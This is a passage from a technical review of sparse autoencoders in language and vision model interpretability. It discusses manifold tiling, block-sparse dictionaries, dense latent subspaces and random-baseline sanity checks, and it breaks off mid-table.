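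Direct estimates of α are also uncertain. Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope autoencoders by firing rate and measured slopes of −0.74 and −0.57, which they interpreted as an α of about 0.5 to 0.7. But in their model frequencies fall as i^(−(1+α)), so the slopes correspond to a = 1 + α, and α would be negative. With a below 1, γ is below 1 for any positive β, and the number of features would keep pace with width. But the latents' slope may be shallower than the features' slope, because tiling divides the most common features most finely, which flattens the distribution of firing rates.

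To measure β, they trained autoencoders on points from the surfaces of spheres. For spheres of six to eight dimensions, the loss kept falling up to at least 10,000 latents, with a β of about 0.05. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, between 0.5 and 2, the autoencoder stopped tiling and the loss stopped falling at about two latents per dimension, one for each positive and negative direction.

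Michaud and colleagues think this is probably the strongest argument against the pathological regime, because real features vary in strength. Engels and colleagues found such variation in the weekday representation, whose overall shape is closer to a cone than a circle.

The likely reason is that a ReLU latent fires wherever a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, which in a plane means on one side of a straight line. The line cuts off a wider range of angles at a larger radius, where the feature is stronger, so no threshold can isolate the same narrow range at every strength. A TopK encoder compares latents with one another, so it can select the latent closest in angle at any radius. The experiments covered only ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders, so the counter-evidence may not extend to TopK.

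### Tests in 2026

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, describe a clear case of tiling. Claude 3.5 Haiku can continue text with a fixed line width, which requires estimating how many characters the current line already contains. Ten latents track this count in a 10-million-latent crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers at once. Each latent is active over its own range. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at about 45 to 65, and for most counts two are active together.

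The average activation vectors for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95 percent of their variance. Changing the activations within those six dimensions changed where the model broke lines. The ten latents reconstruct the curve closely, with slight kinks, so the latents and the curve both describe the same representation. The curve is the simpler description, and Gurnee and colleagues call the extra pieces in the latent description a "complexity tax".

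Bhalla and colleagues distinguished three ways an autoencoder can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the manifold and reconstructs every point on it. In shattering, each latent covers its own region and rarely fires with the others. In dilution, many overlapping latents fire together and no small group accounts for the whole manifold. On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds, autoencoders came closest to capture at k = 4, shattered the manifolds at lower k and diluted them at higher k.

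They then tested five autoencoder designs on Llama 3.1 8B, with L0 values from 64 to 256. For each known manifold, they selected the most useful latents one by one and measured how much of the manifold's variance the selected latents explained together. The explained variance levelled off only when there were far more latents than the manifold had dimensions, which indicates dilution. Some latents covered local ranges, but for years, most of the autoencoders had some latents for the final digit, which fired every ten years, and others for the decade. Such a code could cover a century with 20 latents instead of 100. Autoencoders therefore divide manifolds, but not always into local ranges, and the averages don't show whether wider dictionaries divide them more finely.

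In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) used 844 Gemma Scope autoencoders, covering every layer of two Gemma 2 models, to estimate how fast the error fell with width at each layer. They compared this rate with the geometry of the layer's activation vectors. Two geometric measures, the number of directions in which nearby vectors vary and the curvature, predicted the rate at held-out layers with an R² of 0.83 in one model and 0.96 in the other. Functions of depth alone predicted it less well.

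In a controlled experiment on synthetic surfaces of seven or more dimensions, the number of dimensions alone explained 82 percent of the variation in how fast error fell with autoencoder width, while curvature explained 9 percent. This agrees with the tiling argument, since the distance between neighbouring pieces shrinks more slowly in higher dimensions as pieces are added. But the Gemma measurements describe all the activation vectors at a layer together. Many one-dimensional features switching on and off could also make that set of vectors high-dimensional and hard to approximate locally, so the correlation is weak evidence that individual features are manifolds.

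Autoencoders can also fragment concepts for a reason unrelated to curved features. Vision models divide an image into patches and compute an activation vector for each. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) point out that shuffling the patches doesn't change a standard autoencoder's loss. The loss therefore doesn't encourage the autoencoder to use the same latent for two neighbouring patches of grass, and a latent for grass may miss parts of a lawn.

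Their alternative, Spatial-SAE, has one set of latents that should agree between neighbouring patches and another for local detail. On synthetic data, it recovered concepts better than standard autoencoders in 288 of 300 settings. On the vision model DINOv2, it raised the score for detecting labelled objects and materials from 57.5 to 65.4 with TopK, but reconstruction got worse. These results concern dependence between patches and don't test whether a feature has several dimensions, but they show that fragmented latents with low firing rates are not sufficient evidence of a manifold.

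### Dictionaries made of blocks

If features have several dimensions, a dictionary could use small groups of directions as its units. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) builds such dictionaries and calls them block-sparse featurizers. Each block has b directions and assigns the activation vector b coordinates, which can be positive or negative. The featurizer keeps the k blocks whose coordinate vectors have the largest norms, sets the others to zero and adds up the contributions of those it kept. The norm indicates how strongly a concept is present, and the coordinates indicate where the activation vector lies on the concept's manifold.

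Choosing blocks by length makes the choice independent of how the directions within each block are rotated. It also removes the incentive to tile that arises when each active latent is penalized. An ordinary autoencoder uses up to b active latents to represent a b-dimensional feature faithfully, but only one to approximate it locally. A block counts as one active unit no matter how many of its coordinates are active.

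Blocks also shorten the description of which units are active. Specifying 16 active blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits. If each block has three directions, specifying the same 48 directions individually out of 24,576 takes about 497 bits. Fel and colleagues calculated the total description length for activations of the vision model DINOv3, including the coordinates, the remaining error and the dictionary. With their main design, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions. When they allowed up to 16 dimensions, the average block still used about three.

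On synthetic sums of curves, surfaces and single directions, one block recovered 93 to 97 percent of a feature's variance on average, while a comparable group of ordinary latents recovered 53 percent. In Inception v1, separate neurons and latents respond to curves at different angles, but a single block responded to all of them. Three periodic patterns, repeating every 360, 180 and 120 degrees, accounted for 89 percent of the block's variation. A control with random noise did not produce the 180- and 120-degree patterns, so those two probably come from the network.

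But block dictionaries also divide features. In *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026) repeated the synthetic test with one standard configuration. The blocks recovered 77 percent of the variance on average, compared with 36 percent for ordinary latents. Grouping the ordinary latents after training raised their score to 65 percent. Some manifolds were split between two nearly perpendicular blocks, even when there were exactly as many blocks as features. A rule that prevents overlapping blocks from firing together raised the share of well-recovered manifolds from 77 to 90 percent. In two real vision models, most features were spread over several blocks.

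The block experiments also showed the opposite error, in which up to three one-dimensional features shared a block. A block that uses three dimensions may therefore contain three ordinary features, so the average of three dimensions in DINOv3 does not establish that its features are manifolds. Structured training signals may help separate the cases. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) uses objects in images to guide how it learns groups, and its groups had more coherent meanings than those of three matched methods. The block experiments used synthetic data and vision models, and language models may have fewer features with a spatial or continuous structure.

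### What tiling predicts

If an autoencoder tiles a manifold, neighbouring latents should fire on adjacent values, and both should fire on values in between, as the character-count latents do.

Latents that tile a manifold finely should also point in similar directions to their neighbours. If seven latents are evenly spaced around a circle, each has a cosine similarity of 0.62 with its nearest neighbours. With 24 latents, the similarity is 0.97. Michaud and colleagues looked at several Gemma Scope autoencoders and did not find a large share of latents with neighbours this close. Some dictionaries had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one dictionary they examined, the neighbour in each pair was dead. Close pairs were much more common in an autoencoder for Inception v1, though some may be duplicates. The Gemma results are evidence against very fine tiling in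 those autoencoders, but not against coarse tiling.

Comparing the directions of latents is an unreliable way to find the pieces of a manifold. Bhalla and colleagues took the three most relevant latents for each of three manifolds (colours, weekdays and temperatures), and cosine similarity failed to sort them into the right groups. Statistics on which latents fire together worked better, particularly a model that also detects latents that exclude each other. The pieces of a shattered manifold should rarely fire together, while latents that span it often should.

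This view's most distinctive prediction is that as a dictionary grows, new latents will appear between existing ones on the same manifold, and the old latents will respond to narrower ranges. Under the first view, old latents should keep firing on all inputs that contain their feature. Gurnee and colleagues found the character-count latents in dictionaries of different sizes, although some split according to the line width of the text. For that manifold, at least, the set of latents was stable and did not divide the count into ever finer ranges.

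## The view that activations are part sparse and part dense

Every token in a text has a position, and after every token a language model is more or less certain about what comes next. Such properties are never absent, so a network that represents them uses the same directions on almost every input. On the third view, activation vectors combine this dense content with rarer features, and approximate sparsity holds only for what remains after subtracting the dense part. As a formula:

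x = b + Us + Af + e

Here b is a constant offset, U is a matrix with r columns, and s is a list of r coordinates, most of them non-zero on any given token. A and f are the feature directions and sparse strengths from before, and e is a small error. Unlike b, the dense term Us varies from token to token, but it is low-rank, meaning it always lies within the same r dimensions, with r far below d.

The theory of superposition gives a reason to expect r to be small. Features can share dimensions only if they are rarely active together, so each dense feature takes up roughly a whole dimension that the network could otherwise use for many rare features.

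### Opposite-pointing pairs

A standard autoencoder has no separate term for dense content, so it has to use latents for it. A coordinate that takes both signs needs two latents with opposite directions, one for each sign. On almost every token, one of the two is active, so 24 such coordinates would use almost half of a budget of k = 50 active latents per token.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues found many such pairs in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, which covers latents that fire on more than 10 percent of tokens. They scored each latent by looking for the partner that gives the largest value of

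(cosine of the two encoder directions) × (cosine of the two decoder directions)

The product is close to 1 when both cosines are close to −1. Near-duplicate latents would also score close to 1, but the team didn't find any. Most latents that fired on more than 30 percent of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern held for TopK and JumpReLU autoencoders, and for both GPT-2 and Google's Gemma 2 2B.

Toy networks also store pairs of sparse features in opposite directions, so this arrangement doesn't prove that the content is dense. But frequent, independent features interfere too much to share a dimension, so a pair of dense latents more likely represents either a single axis with two signs or two mutually exclusive properties. *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, an earlier workshop paper by Sun and colleagues, reports that the latents in a pair never fire together, which fits both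 interpretations.

Vision models show similar signs. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, trained an autoencoder with 32,000 latents on DINOv2 and found pairs of opposite latents for contrasts such as white and black shirts. They also found dense latents for a patch's position in the image, which every patch has. DINOv2 compresses position into about two dimensions by its last layers.

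### Retraining without the dense subspace

Dense latents might instead come from how autoencoders are set up. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an L0 penalty controls the mean firing rate across latents but not the spread, so it does little to prevent dense latents if they help reconstruction.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure alone produces them, using layer 25, the last layer of Gemma 2 2B:

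1. They trained a TopK autoencoder on a billion tokens and identified its dense latents.
2. From every activation vector, they removed the part that lay in the subspace spanned by those latents.
3. They trained a new autoencoder on the altered vectors.
4. As a control, they removed the subspace of an equal number of non-dense latents and trained a third autoencoder.

The autoencoder trained without the dense subspace learned far fewer dense latents than the other two. This happened with dictionaries of both 16,384 and 32,768 latents.

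If the training procedure alone produced dense latents, the second autoencoder should have learned a new set in the remaining directions. It learned very few, so dense latents must depend on something in the directions that the team removed. In the control, removing a different subspace spanned by the same number of latents didn't have this effect. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because the number of dense latents stabilized within about 100,000 steps.

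The control matched the number of latents but not the variance they account for. Latents that fire constantly probably account for much more variance than the same number of rare ones. A sceptic could therefore argue that autoencoders produce dense latents wherever variance is concentrated, whatever the network represents there. Sun and colleagues also suspect that some dense latents are noisy mixtures of sparse features. The experiment can't rule this out, because removing the subspace would remove those features too.

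The individual directions of dense latents are less reliable than the subspace they span. The workshop paper reports that autoencoders with different random starting weights found the same dense subspace but different latents within it. The theory of Peng and colleagues may explain this, because its recovery guarantee doesn't cover features that rarely appear apart, such as two that are present on almost every token. An autoencoder can replace the directions of two such features with combinations of them.

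### What dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues sorted the dense latents of Gemma 2 2B into six classes, using a different automated test for each.

| Class | What the latents track | Where they are most common |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text | Before layer 10 for sentences and paragraphs, all layers for the whole text |
| Context-binding | The idea currently under discussion | Middle layers |
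| Nullspace | Directions with little direct effect on which token comes next | Last layers |
| Alphabet | The first letter of the next token | Last layer |
| Meaningful-word | Whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| PCA | The direction of greatest variance | No single range given |

The nullspace class includes a signal that is plausibly dense by nature. Before Gemma predicts a token, it rescales the activation vector to a standard length. If the vector extends further in a direction that has little effect on the output layer, the rescaling shrinks its other components, and the prediction becomes less certain. One pair of nullspace latents closely tracked the entropy of the model's predictions, a measure of their uncertainty. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, but the effect was much smaller with the rescaling factor held fixed. Some other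 nullspace latents had almost no effect on entropy, so their function remains unknown.

Context-binding latents challenge the idea that each direction has one fixed meaning. One pair separated facts about a casino from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. The team pushed activations toward one latent or the other and used another language model to judge which of the two ideas the resulting text was closer to. For the 11 pairs that responded best, the judge was undecided in 2 to 5 percent of cases when it compared the output with examples from the same text, and in 53 to 80 percent when the examples came from other texts. The latents may mark whichever topic is active, though they could also represent an abstract property that nobody has recognised.

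Alphabet latents are weaker evidence for the view. They made up a fifth of the dense latents at layer 25, but the examples that Sun and colleagues list fire on only 11 to 16 percent of tokens, so a threshold of 20 percent would exclude them all. Latents for two-letter beginnings such as "br" fire on about 0.6 percent of tokens, so this part of the dictionary looks more like a range from broad to narrow features than a separate dense component.

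The six classes cover less than half of the dense latents. The dense subspace also changes with depth, so a single set of directions can't describe the dense part of the whole network. The first five layers share one subspace, layers 10 to 22 share another, and the last few layers differ from both.

### Penalising dense latents

Autoencoders can also learn dictionaries with hardly any dense latents. Smith and colleagues did this by adding a term to the usual penalty that grows with the square of the firing rate. For a latent with firing rate p, the penalty is proportional to

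p + p²/p₀

where p₀ sets the rate above which the second term dominates. They trained dictionaries of about 131,000 latents on Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated latents that fired on more than about 10 percent of tokens, and reconstruction was only slightly worse at the same L0.

This result does not show that the network lacks dense content, because the penalty is lower when a dense latent is split into rarer ones. With p₀ = 0.1, a latent that fires on 40 percent of tokens has a penalty of 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. Eight latents that fire on 5 percent each cover the same number of tokens with a total penalty of 0.6. An ordinary L0 penalty would be 0.4 in both cases. Smith and colleagues raised this possibility and were unsure whether removing dense latents was a sensible aim.

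### A bottleneck for the dense part

A more direct test of the view is to give the dense content its own place in the autoencoder. Deng, Jin and colleagues, in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, added a small linear bottleneck that runs in parallel with the latents. The reconstruction then has the form

x̂ = b + U(Vx) + Dz

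where V reduces the activation vector to r numbers and U maps them back to d dimensions. No sparsity limit applies to these r numbers, so the bottleneck can represent content that is present on every token without using up any of the active latents.

A bottleneck with r = 24 cut the number of dense latents by up to 84 percent at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, where d is 2,304. Deng and colleagues found that it improved both BatchTopK autoencoders and Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn a nested series of dictionaries. At the same sparsity, a few latents became more useful for classifying text, and removing the latents for one concept affected that concept more selectively.

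The bottleneck had captured the directions of greatest variance, known as the top principal components, and the outlier dimensions. This seems to conflict with Sun and colleagues' finding that, apart from one pair, few dense latents lie in the top five principal components. Both findings can be true if most dense latents lie in the next twenty or so components.

Deng and colleagues then removed different parts of the activations and measured the effect on the model's cross-entropy, its error in predicting the next token.

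| Part removed | Cross-entropy compared with the intact model |
|---|---|
| The part absorbed by the bottleneck | 7.5 times |
| The top 24 principal components | 2.8 times |
| The 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the absorbed part | 2.9 times |

The absorbed part and the top 24 principal components occupy nearly the same subspace, but removing one has a very different effect from removing the other. Variance alone is therefore a poor way to identify the directions the model depends on most.

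A 7.5-fold increase in cross-entropy is so large that it is hard to interpret as a measure of lost information. Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly would give a cross-entropy of about 12.5. The damaged model does worse than that unless the intact model's cross-entropy is below 1.7, which would be unusually low for a model of this size on ordinary text. Removing the absorbed part probably gives later layers vectors unlike any they received in training, especially if it removes the large constant values in the outlier dimensions. The experiment shows that the model needs these 24 dimensions to function, but doesn't establish that they contain most of the model's information about a text.

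The absorbed part also carries information about subject matter. A classifier identified the topic of questions from MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in many subjects, with 98.7 percent accuracy. Removing the absorbed part reduced accuracy to chance, while removing 2,048 latents associated with the topics hardly changed it. Deng and colleagues conclude that a sparse dictionary stores the dense content redundantly across a very large number of latents.

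*A is for Absorption* (2024) describes a process that could cause this redundancy, in which latents for rare features absorb a more frequent feature that occurs with them, like the earlier "pet and cat" mixture. If this happens throughout the dictionary, thousands of rare latents will each contain part of the dense content.

Topic, however, is an awkward example of a property with no sparse description. Suppose a network places 50 topics at 50 different points in a 24-dimensional subspace. Almost all 24 coordinates are non-zero on every token, but a dictionary with one entry per topic would describe the same vectors with a single active entry, and each entry would rarely be active. A property such as position or confidence is a better example, because it has some value on every token and doesn't divide naturally into rare alternatives.

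### How much a small dense part matters

Supporters of the first view can accept everything in this section and reply that a few dozen dense dimensions change very little, and that approximate sparsity as defined earlier still holds. Each dense coordinate adds two entries to the dictionary and about one active entry per token. With r = 24, a network that otherwise has 100 active features out of ten million now has 124 active out of 10,000,048. By the sparse recovery formula with C = 2, the number of dimensions required rises from about 2,300 to 2,800, still well below 4,096. Subtracting the dense part first would require a smaller increase, since that part takes up only 24 dimensions.

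The reply depends on r being small. At layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, the 21 dense alphabet latents make up a fifth of all dense latents, so there are about 105 dense latents. They span at most 105 of the 2,304 dimensions, or about half that if they all come in opposite pairs. Both bounds are larger than 24 but still a small part of the space.

Counting dense latents may miss dense content that grows over the course of a text. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) measured the intrinsic dimension of activations at each token position, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary, and found that it rose steadily with position. The paper also modeled each activation vector as a combination of the vectors for earlier tokens, and 500 earlier tokens accounted for up to 80 percent of its variance. Any 500 vectors would reproduce part of a new one, but a comparison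 signal with constant statistics showed much less structure.

Lubana and colleagues therefore divided activations into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a sparse part for new information. They placed no sparsity penalty on the predictable part. On Gemma 2 2B, the predictable part supplied 74 to 81 percent of the reconstruction's length but explained only 11 to 17 percent of the variance, while the sparse part explained 64 to 66 percent. Much of the predictable part therefore seems to be nearly constant, like the offset b, which weakens the objection. The dimension could also grow because more sparse features become active. In that case a fixed k would be wrong, but the activations could still be sparse.

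A latent's firing pattern may also understate how often its content is present. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the signal along a latent's direction continues after the latent has stopped firing. Adding a contribution from the latents active on earlier tokens reduced the reconstruction error on later ones, but not when the activations were shuffled. Many such weak signals would make the sparse part less sparse than L0 suggests. Approximate sparsity allows many small entries, so it would still hold if the combined size of these signals was small.

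A dense component spread thinly over hundreds of dimensions would weaken the reply most. A rank-24 bottleneck couldn't capture it, and no single direction would be strong enough to produce an obvious dense latent. It would instead add to the error that remains however wide the autoencoder becomes.

The reply also concerns only how compactly a dictionary can describe activations. For understanding how a model works, the dense part's role matters more than its size. When Deng and colleagues removed 24 dimensions, about 1 percent of the total, the model could no longer predict text. A researcher who explained only the sparse remainder would leave out dimensions that the whole computation relies on.

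### Predictions

If dense latents reflect a fixed part of the network, their number should stay roughly constant as dictionaries grow, while other latents become rarer. In April 2025, Anthropic reported a result from a transcoder that fits this prediction. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts the outputs of a model's layers. Even with 30 million latents, some fired on a large share of tokens, and the researchers found plausible meanings for six of the ten densest, including content words, newlines and commas. They were surprised that the transcoder hadn't split these latents into rarer ones. The dense latents did not form opposite pairs, but there was no strong reason to expect them to, because a transcoder represents transformations rather than activation vectors.

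The view also implies that an autoencoder with k active latents and a bottleneck of rank r should reconstruct about as well as an ordinary one with k + r active latents. Once r exceeds the true number of dense dimensions, increasing it further should help much less, because each added dimension would represent content that is usually absent. If the error instead fell smoothly as r grew, there would be no clear boundary between a dense part and a sparse part.

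Finally, if this view is right, penalising dense latents should spread the dense content across rarer latents rather than remove it. These rarer latents should have directions in the same subspace, and together they should fire on most tokens. Researchers could look for such groups in Gemma Scope 2, whose training included a penalty on dense latents.

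## The view that the autoencoder imposes the sparsity, and tests against random controls

The fourth, sceptical view is that the autoencoder causes both the sparse codes of language model activations and the low firing rates in wide dictionaries, and would produce them from any data.

A sceptic can accept that activations have structure and still deny that a typical activation vector really combines a few active features. The activations may form clusters, lie along curves or vary mostly in a few directions, and an autoencoder would approximate each of these structures with sparse sums. Many latents would even have recognisable meanings, because similar texts produce similar vectors.

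Good reconstruction, interpretable latents and successful edits are evidence against this view only if autoencoders do worse when there are no learned sparse features to find. Researchers have tested whether they do by changing one part of the procedure at a time.

| Control | What it tests | Result that would support the sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors in place of activations | The data | Activations look no sparser than random vectors |
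| A network with random weights | The network's training | Latents score as well as those from a trained network |
| An autoencoder with random directions | The autoencoder's training | It scores as well as a fully trained autoencoder |
| Artificial data with known features | The evaluation metric | Scores are high although the autoencoder missed the features |

### The strong feature hypothesis

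Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguished two claims in a 2024 essay, *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong*. The weak claim is that some properties of the input have their own directions in a network, and the strong claim is that such features account for everything the network represents and computes. Finding a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge supports the weak claim, but even thousands of such latents would not establish the strong one.

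Smith borrows an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a programmer complains that a rival's chess program thinks it should get its queen out early. The complaint is accurate, but no line of code or stored value corresponds to this tendency, which results from many rules working together. A neural network could have similar tendencies, and a dictionary of directions would not list them.

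An autoencoder can't help test the strong claim, because it represents every vector as a sum of directions. But Smith's argument doesn't count against approximate sparsity, because a network's activations could be sums of a few features even if some of its behaviour had no feature of its own.

### Encoder designs and the shapes they can find

An autoencoder's design also affects which structures it can find. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) analyse each latent's receptive field, the set of activation vectors on which the latent is active. A latent responds to a single concept only if its receptive field contains that concept's vectors and excludes all others. Each encoder design allows only certain shapes of receptive field, so it works well only if concepts are arranged to fit those shapes. They call this correspondence a duality between the design and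 the geometry of concepts.

A ReLU or JumpReLU latent activates for every input on one side of a flat boundary, so these designs assume that such a boundary can separate each concept from the rest. TopK keeps only the k latents with the largest activations, and which ones it keeps depends mainly on the input vector's angle. It therefore assumes that concepts differ in angle and that they all need the same number of latents.

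A simple case shows what a flat boundary misses. Suppose five equally common concepts form tight clusters on a line, at positions −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. A latent with a threshold at 1.5 isolates the concept at 2. But any latent that fires on the concept at 0 must also fire on everything to its left or everything to its right, which includes two other concepts. At best, a third of its activations are correct. Its F1 score, which combines the share of activations that are correct (precision) with the share of the concept's inputs that it catches (recall), is then at most

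2 × (1/3 × 1) / (1/3 + 1) = 0.5

Hindupur and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment with clusters at different distances from the centre of a plane. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders reached an F1 score of 1 for a distant cluster but never exceeded 0.5 for one close to the centre. A combination of latents can still carry the information. In the example with five clusters, two latents with thresholds at −0.5 and 0.5 identify the middle concept, because only the first fires on it. But no single latent corresponds to the concept, so a researcher who interprets latents one by one would miss it.

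They tested the other assumption with five clusters that had 6, 14, 30, 62 and 126 dimensions. TopK autoencoders used the same number of latents, k, for every cluster, and explained 80 percent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded its number of dimensions. ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders used more latents for clusters with more dimensions. Differences in L0 between inputs can therefore carry information about the data in these two designs, but not in TopK autoencoders, where L0 is fixed at k.

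They also built an autoencoder, SpaDE, for concepts that flat boundaries can't separate. It compares an activation vector with a set of learned points and activates the latents whose points are nearest. It reached an F1 score of 1 on both the distant and the central cluster. On activations of the vision model DINOv2 for ten image classes, it had the most selective latents of the four designs, with a perfect score for four classes.

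SpaDE also makes an assumption, which is that distance separates concepts. All the experiments used concepts that exclude one another, such as image classes or parts of speech. If a vector combined 100 features, its position would depend on all of them, and an autoencoder based on distance might need a separate point for each common combination. So the experiments show that different autoencoders find different concepts in the same activations, but they don't test whether activations combine a few features.

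### Comparing activations with random data

Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) ran an early test of the data itself in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*. They wanted to estimate how many features are active in a typical vector. Counting non-zero strengths did not work well, because tiny strengths that contribute almost nothing still change the count.

Their measure, the normalised loss, divides the usual L1-penalised loss by λ times the largest strength:

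normalised loss = (squared error + λ × sum of strengths) / (λ × largest strength)

They average both the numerator and the largest strength over all vectors. If reconstruction is perfect and k features are active at equal strength, the result is k. If the strengths are unequal, weaker features count for less. The compressible list from earlier (16, 8, 4, 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) scores 31.875/16, or about 2, while the dense list of eight 6s scores 8.

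The error term stops a code from looking sparse just because it leaves out most of the vector. Deng, Tao and Benton set λ to about a tenth of the largest strength where tuning it was practical. At that setting, a squared error equal to a tenth of the largest strength squared raises the score by 1.

They checked the measure on artificial vectors with 256 dimensions, built from 1,024 random directions. It closely matched the true number of active features up to about 20, counting a feature at half strength as half a feature, and then levelled off. It also separated sparse data from three kinds of data without sparse features:

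- Gaussian vectors;
- vectors in random directions whose lengths vary enormously;
- vectors whose entries are randomly +1 or −1.

The count of non-zero strengths failed to separate the second kind from sparse data, and the unnormalised loss failed to separate the first.

Deng, Tao and Benton then applied the measure to the token embeddings of small language models, including BERT models and GPT-2. These embeddings are the vectors that first represent each token in a model. Every model scored much lower than Gaussian vectors. The scores were in the range where the measure had been accurate on artificial data, which corresponds to roughly 20 active features or fewer. They rose more slowly than the number of dimensions. In four BERT models, all the layers after the embeddings were also sparse by this measure, and the first and last layers had the lowest scores. The codes for these layers explained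 at least 98 percent of the variance.

These results are evidence against the strongest sceptical view, that activations look no sparser than noise. But the comparison was with a standard Gaussian, which has equal variance in every direction. If nearly all of a Gaussian's variance lay in five of its 256 dimensions, about five latents could reconstruct each vector. The score would then be at most about 5, even though no feature is ever inactive. A Gaussian with the same variances and correlations as the activations would have been a fairer control.

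A dominant direction can also lower the score. If one strength is 1,000 and fifty others are 10, the sum is 1,500 and the score is 1.5. Subtracting the average vector first, as Deng, Tao and Benton did for the embeddings, removes such a component only if it is constant.

Deng, Tao and Benton warn that the measure has the opposite problem when features far outnumber dimensions, because sparse data then start to look Gaussian. Sample size is part of the difficulty. With 16,384 vectors and 20 of 1,024 features active in each, each feature occurs about 320 times. With a million features, the average feature would occur once in every three samples of this size, so no method could learn its direction from one sample. Deng, Tao and Benton tested up to eight features per dimension, whereas ten million features in 4,096 dimensions would be about 2,400 per dimension. A high score on a large language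 model would therefore not refute the first view. This problem can't explain the low scores on small models, because it makes sparse data look dense.

### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Random vectors are an easy control to beat, because text itself is sparse. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, and most tokens are rare. A network could pass this structure on without having learned anything. If x = Af for a sparse list f, multiplying x by any matrix W gives

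Wx = (WA)f

This is the same sparse list with a different set of directions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested how much a network's training matters. They trained TopK autoencoders with k = 32 on Pythia language models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and compared the trained models with versions that had random weights. In a further control, they kept the trained weights but replaced each token's embedding with new random noise every time the token appeared.

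They scored latents with a standard automated method. A language model reads texts on which a latent fires and writes an explanation. A language model then uses the explanation to judge whether highlighted tokens in other texts activate the latent. For the largest Pythia model, the scores from the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The randomised models' reconstruction quality was also closer to the trained model's than to the noise control's.

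The gap in interpretability scores between trained and random models was wider when the models were small. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found that these scores clearly separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. So the overlap in scores depends on model size, and perhaps on autoencoder size, since Heap and colleagues gave each autoencoder 64 times as many latents as the model had dimensions.

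The overlap arises partly because typical latents in the randomised models fired on a single word, such as "tasks", "small" or "papers", and an explanation of such a latent is easy to write and apply. The autoencoders for the largest model had 262,144 latents for a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, enough for five latents per token. Single-word latents are sparse because each word appears in only a small part of the text.

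Heap and colleagues measured this difference with the entropy of each latent's activation over tokens, which is low when a latent fires on one token and high when it fires on many. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in randomised ones. Only the trained models had many latents that fired on a variety of tokens and still matched their explanations. Training therefore creates something for an autoencoder to find, but the average interpretability score doesn't capture it.

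A random network may also make its inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues passed both sparse and Gaussian vectors through a small random network with one hidden ReLU layer and trained autoencoders on the outputs. The sparse inputs were much easier to encode sparsely than the Gaussian ones, but the two sets of outputs differed only slightly in this respect. Word embeddings also became easier to encode after passing through a random network. This is a further problem for the comparison with Gaussian vectors, since an untrained layer's activations may already be sparser than a Gaussian.

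A sharper test uses properties that a network has to compute. Shi and colleagues describe work by Karvonen and colleagues on models trained to predict moves in written records of chess games. These models need to track the state of the board, which no single move reveals. Karvonen and colleagues measured how well individual latents identified properties of the board, and how well they could reconstruct the board from groups of high-precision latents.

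| Source of the activations | Identifying board properties | Rebuilding the board |
|---|---|---|
| Trained chess model | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Same model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Linear probes on the trained model | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The first two rows give the best results for autoencoders, and the last row gives results for probes, which are classifiers trained directly on known board states. The trained and random networks differ greatly here, which counts against the idea that autoencoders only return the structure of their input. But the gap between autoencoders and probes shows that the autoencoders missed much of what the model represents.

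Even in chess, some scores partly reflected the input. The rebuilding score was still 0.52 at the first layer, where probes found little information about the board, because many pieces remain on their starting squares. The score fell to 0.01 when Karvonen and colleagues excluded those squares.

### Autoencoders with frozen random directions

The next control keeps the trained network but removes part of the autoencoder's training. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and compared the normal version with three restricted ones. The first kept the decoder directions fixed at random values. The second let the decoder directions move, but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting values at 0.8 or above. The third kept the encoder weights fixed at random values, so the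 autoencoder could learn the threshold at which each latent became active but not what the latent measured.

The table below gives scores for BatchTopK autoencoders with an L0 of 160. Probing measures how accurately the most relevant latent, or the five most relevant, can classify texts by properties such as sentiment or topic. A random guess scores 0.5. Editing measures whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country a city is in, without altering others.

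| Score | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder frozen | Encoder frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing with one latent | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
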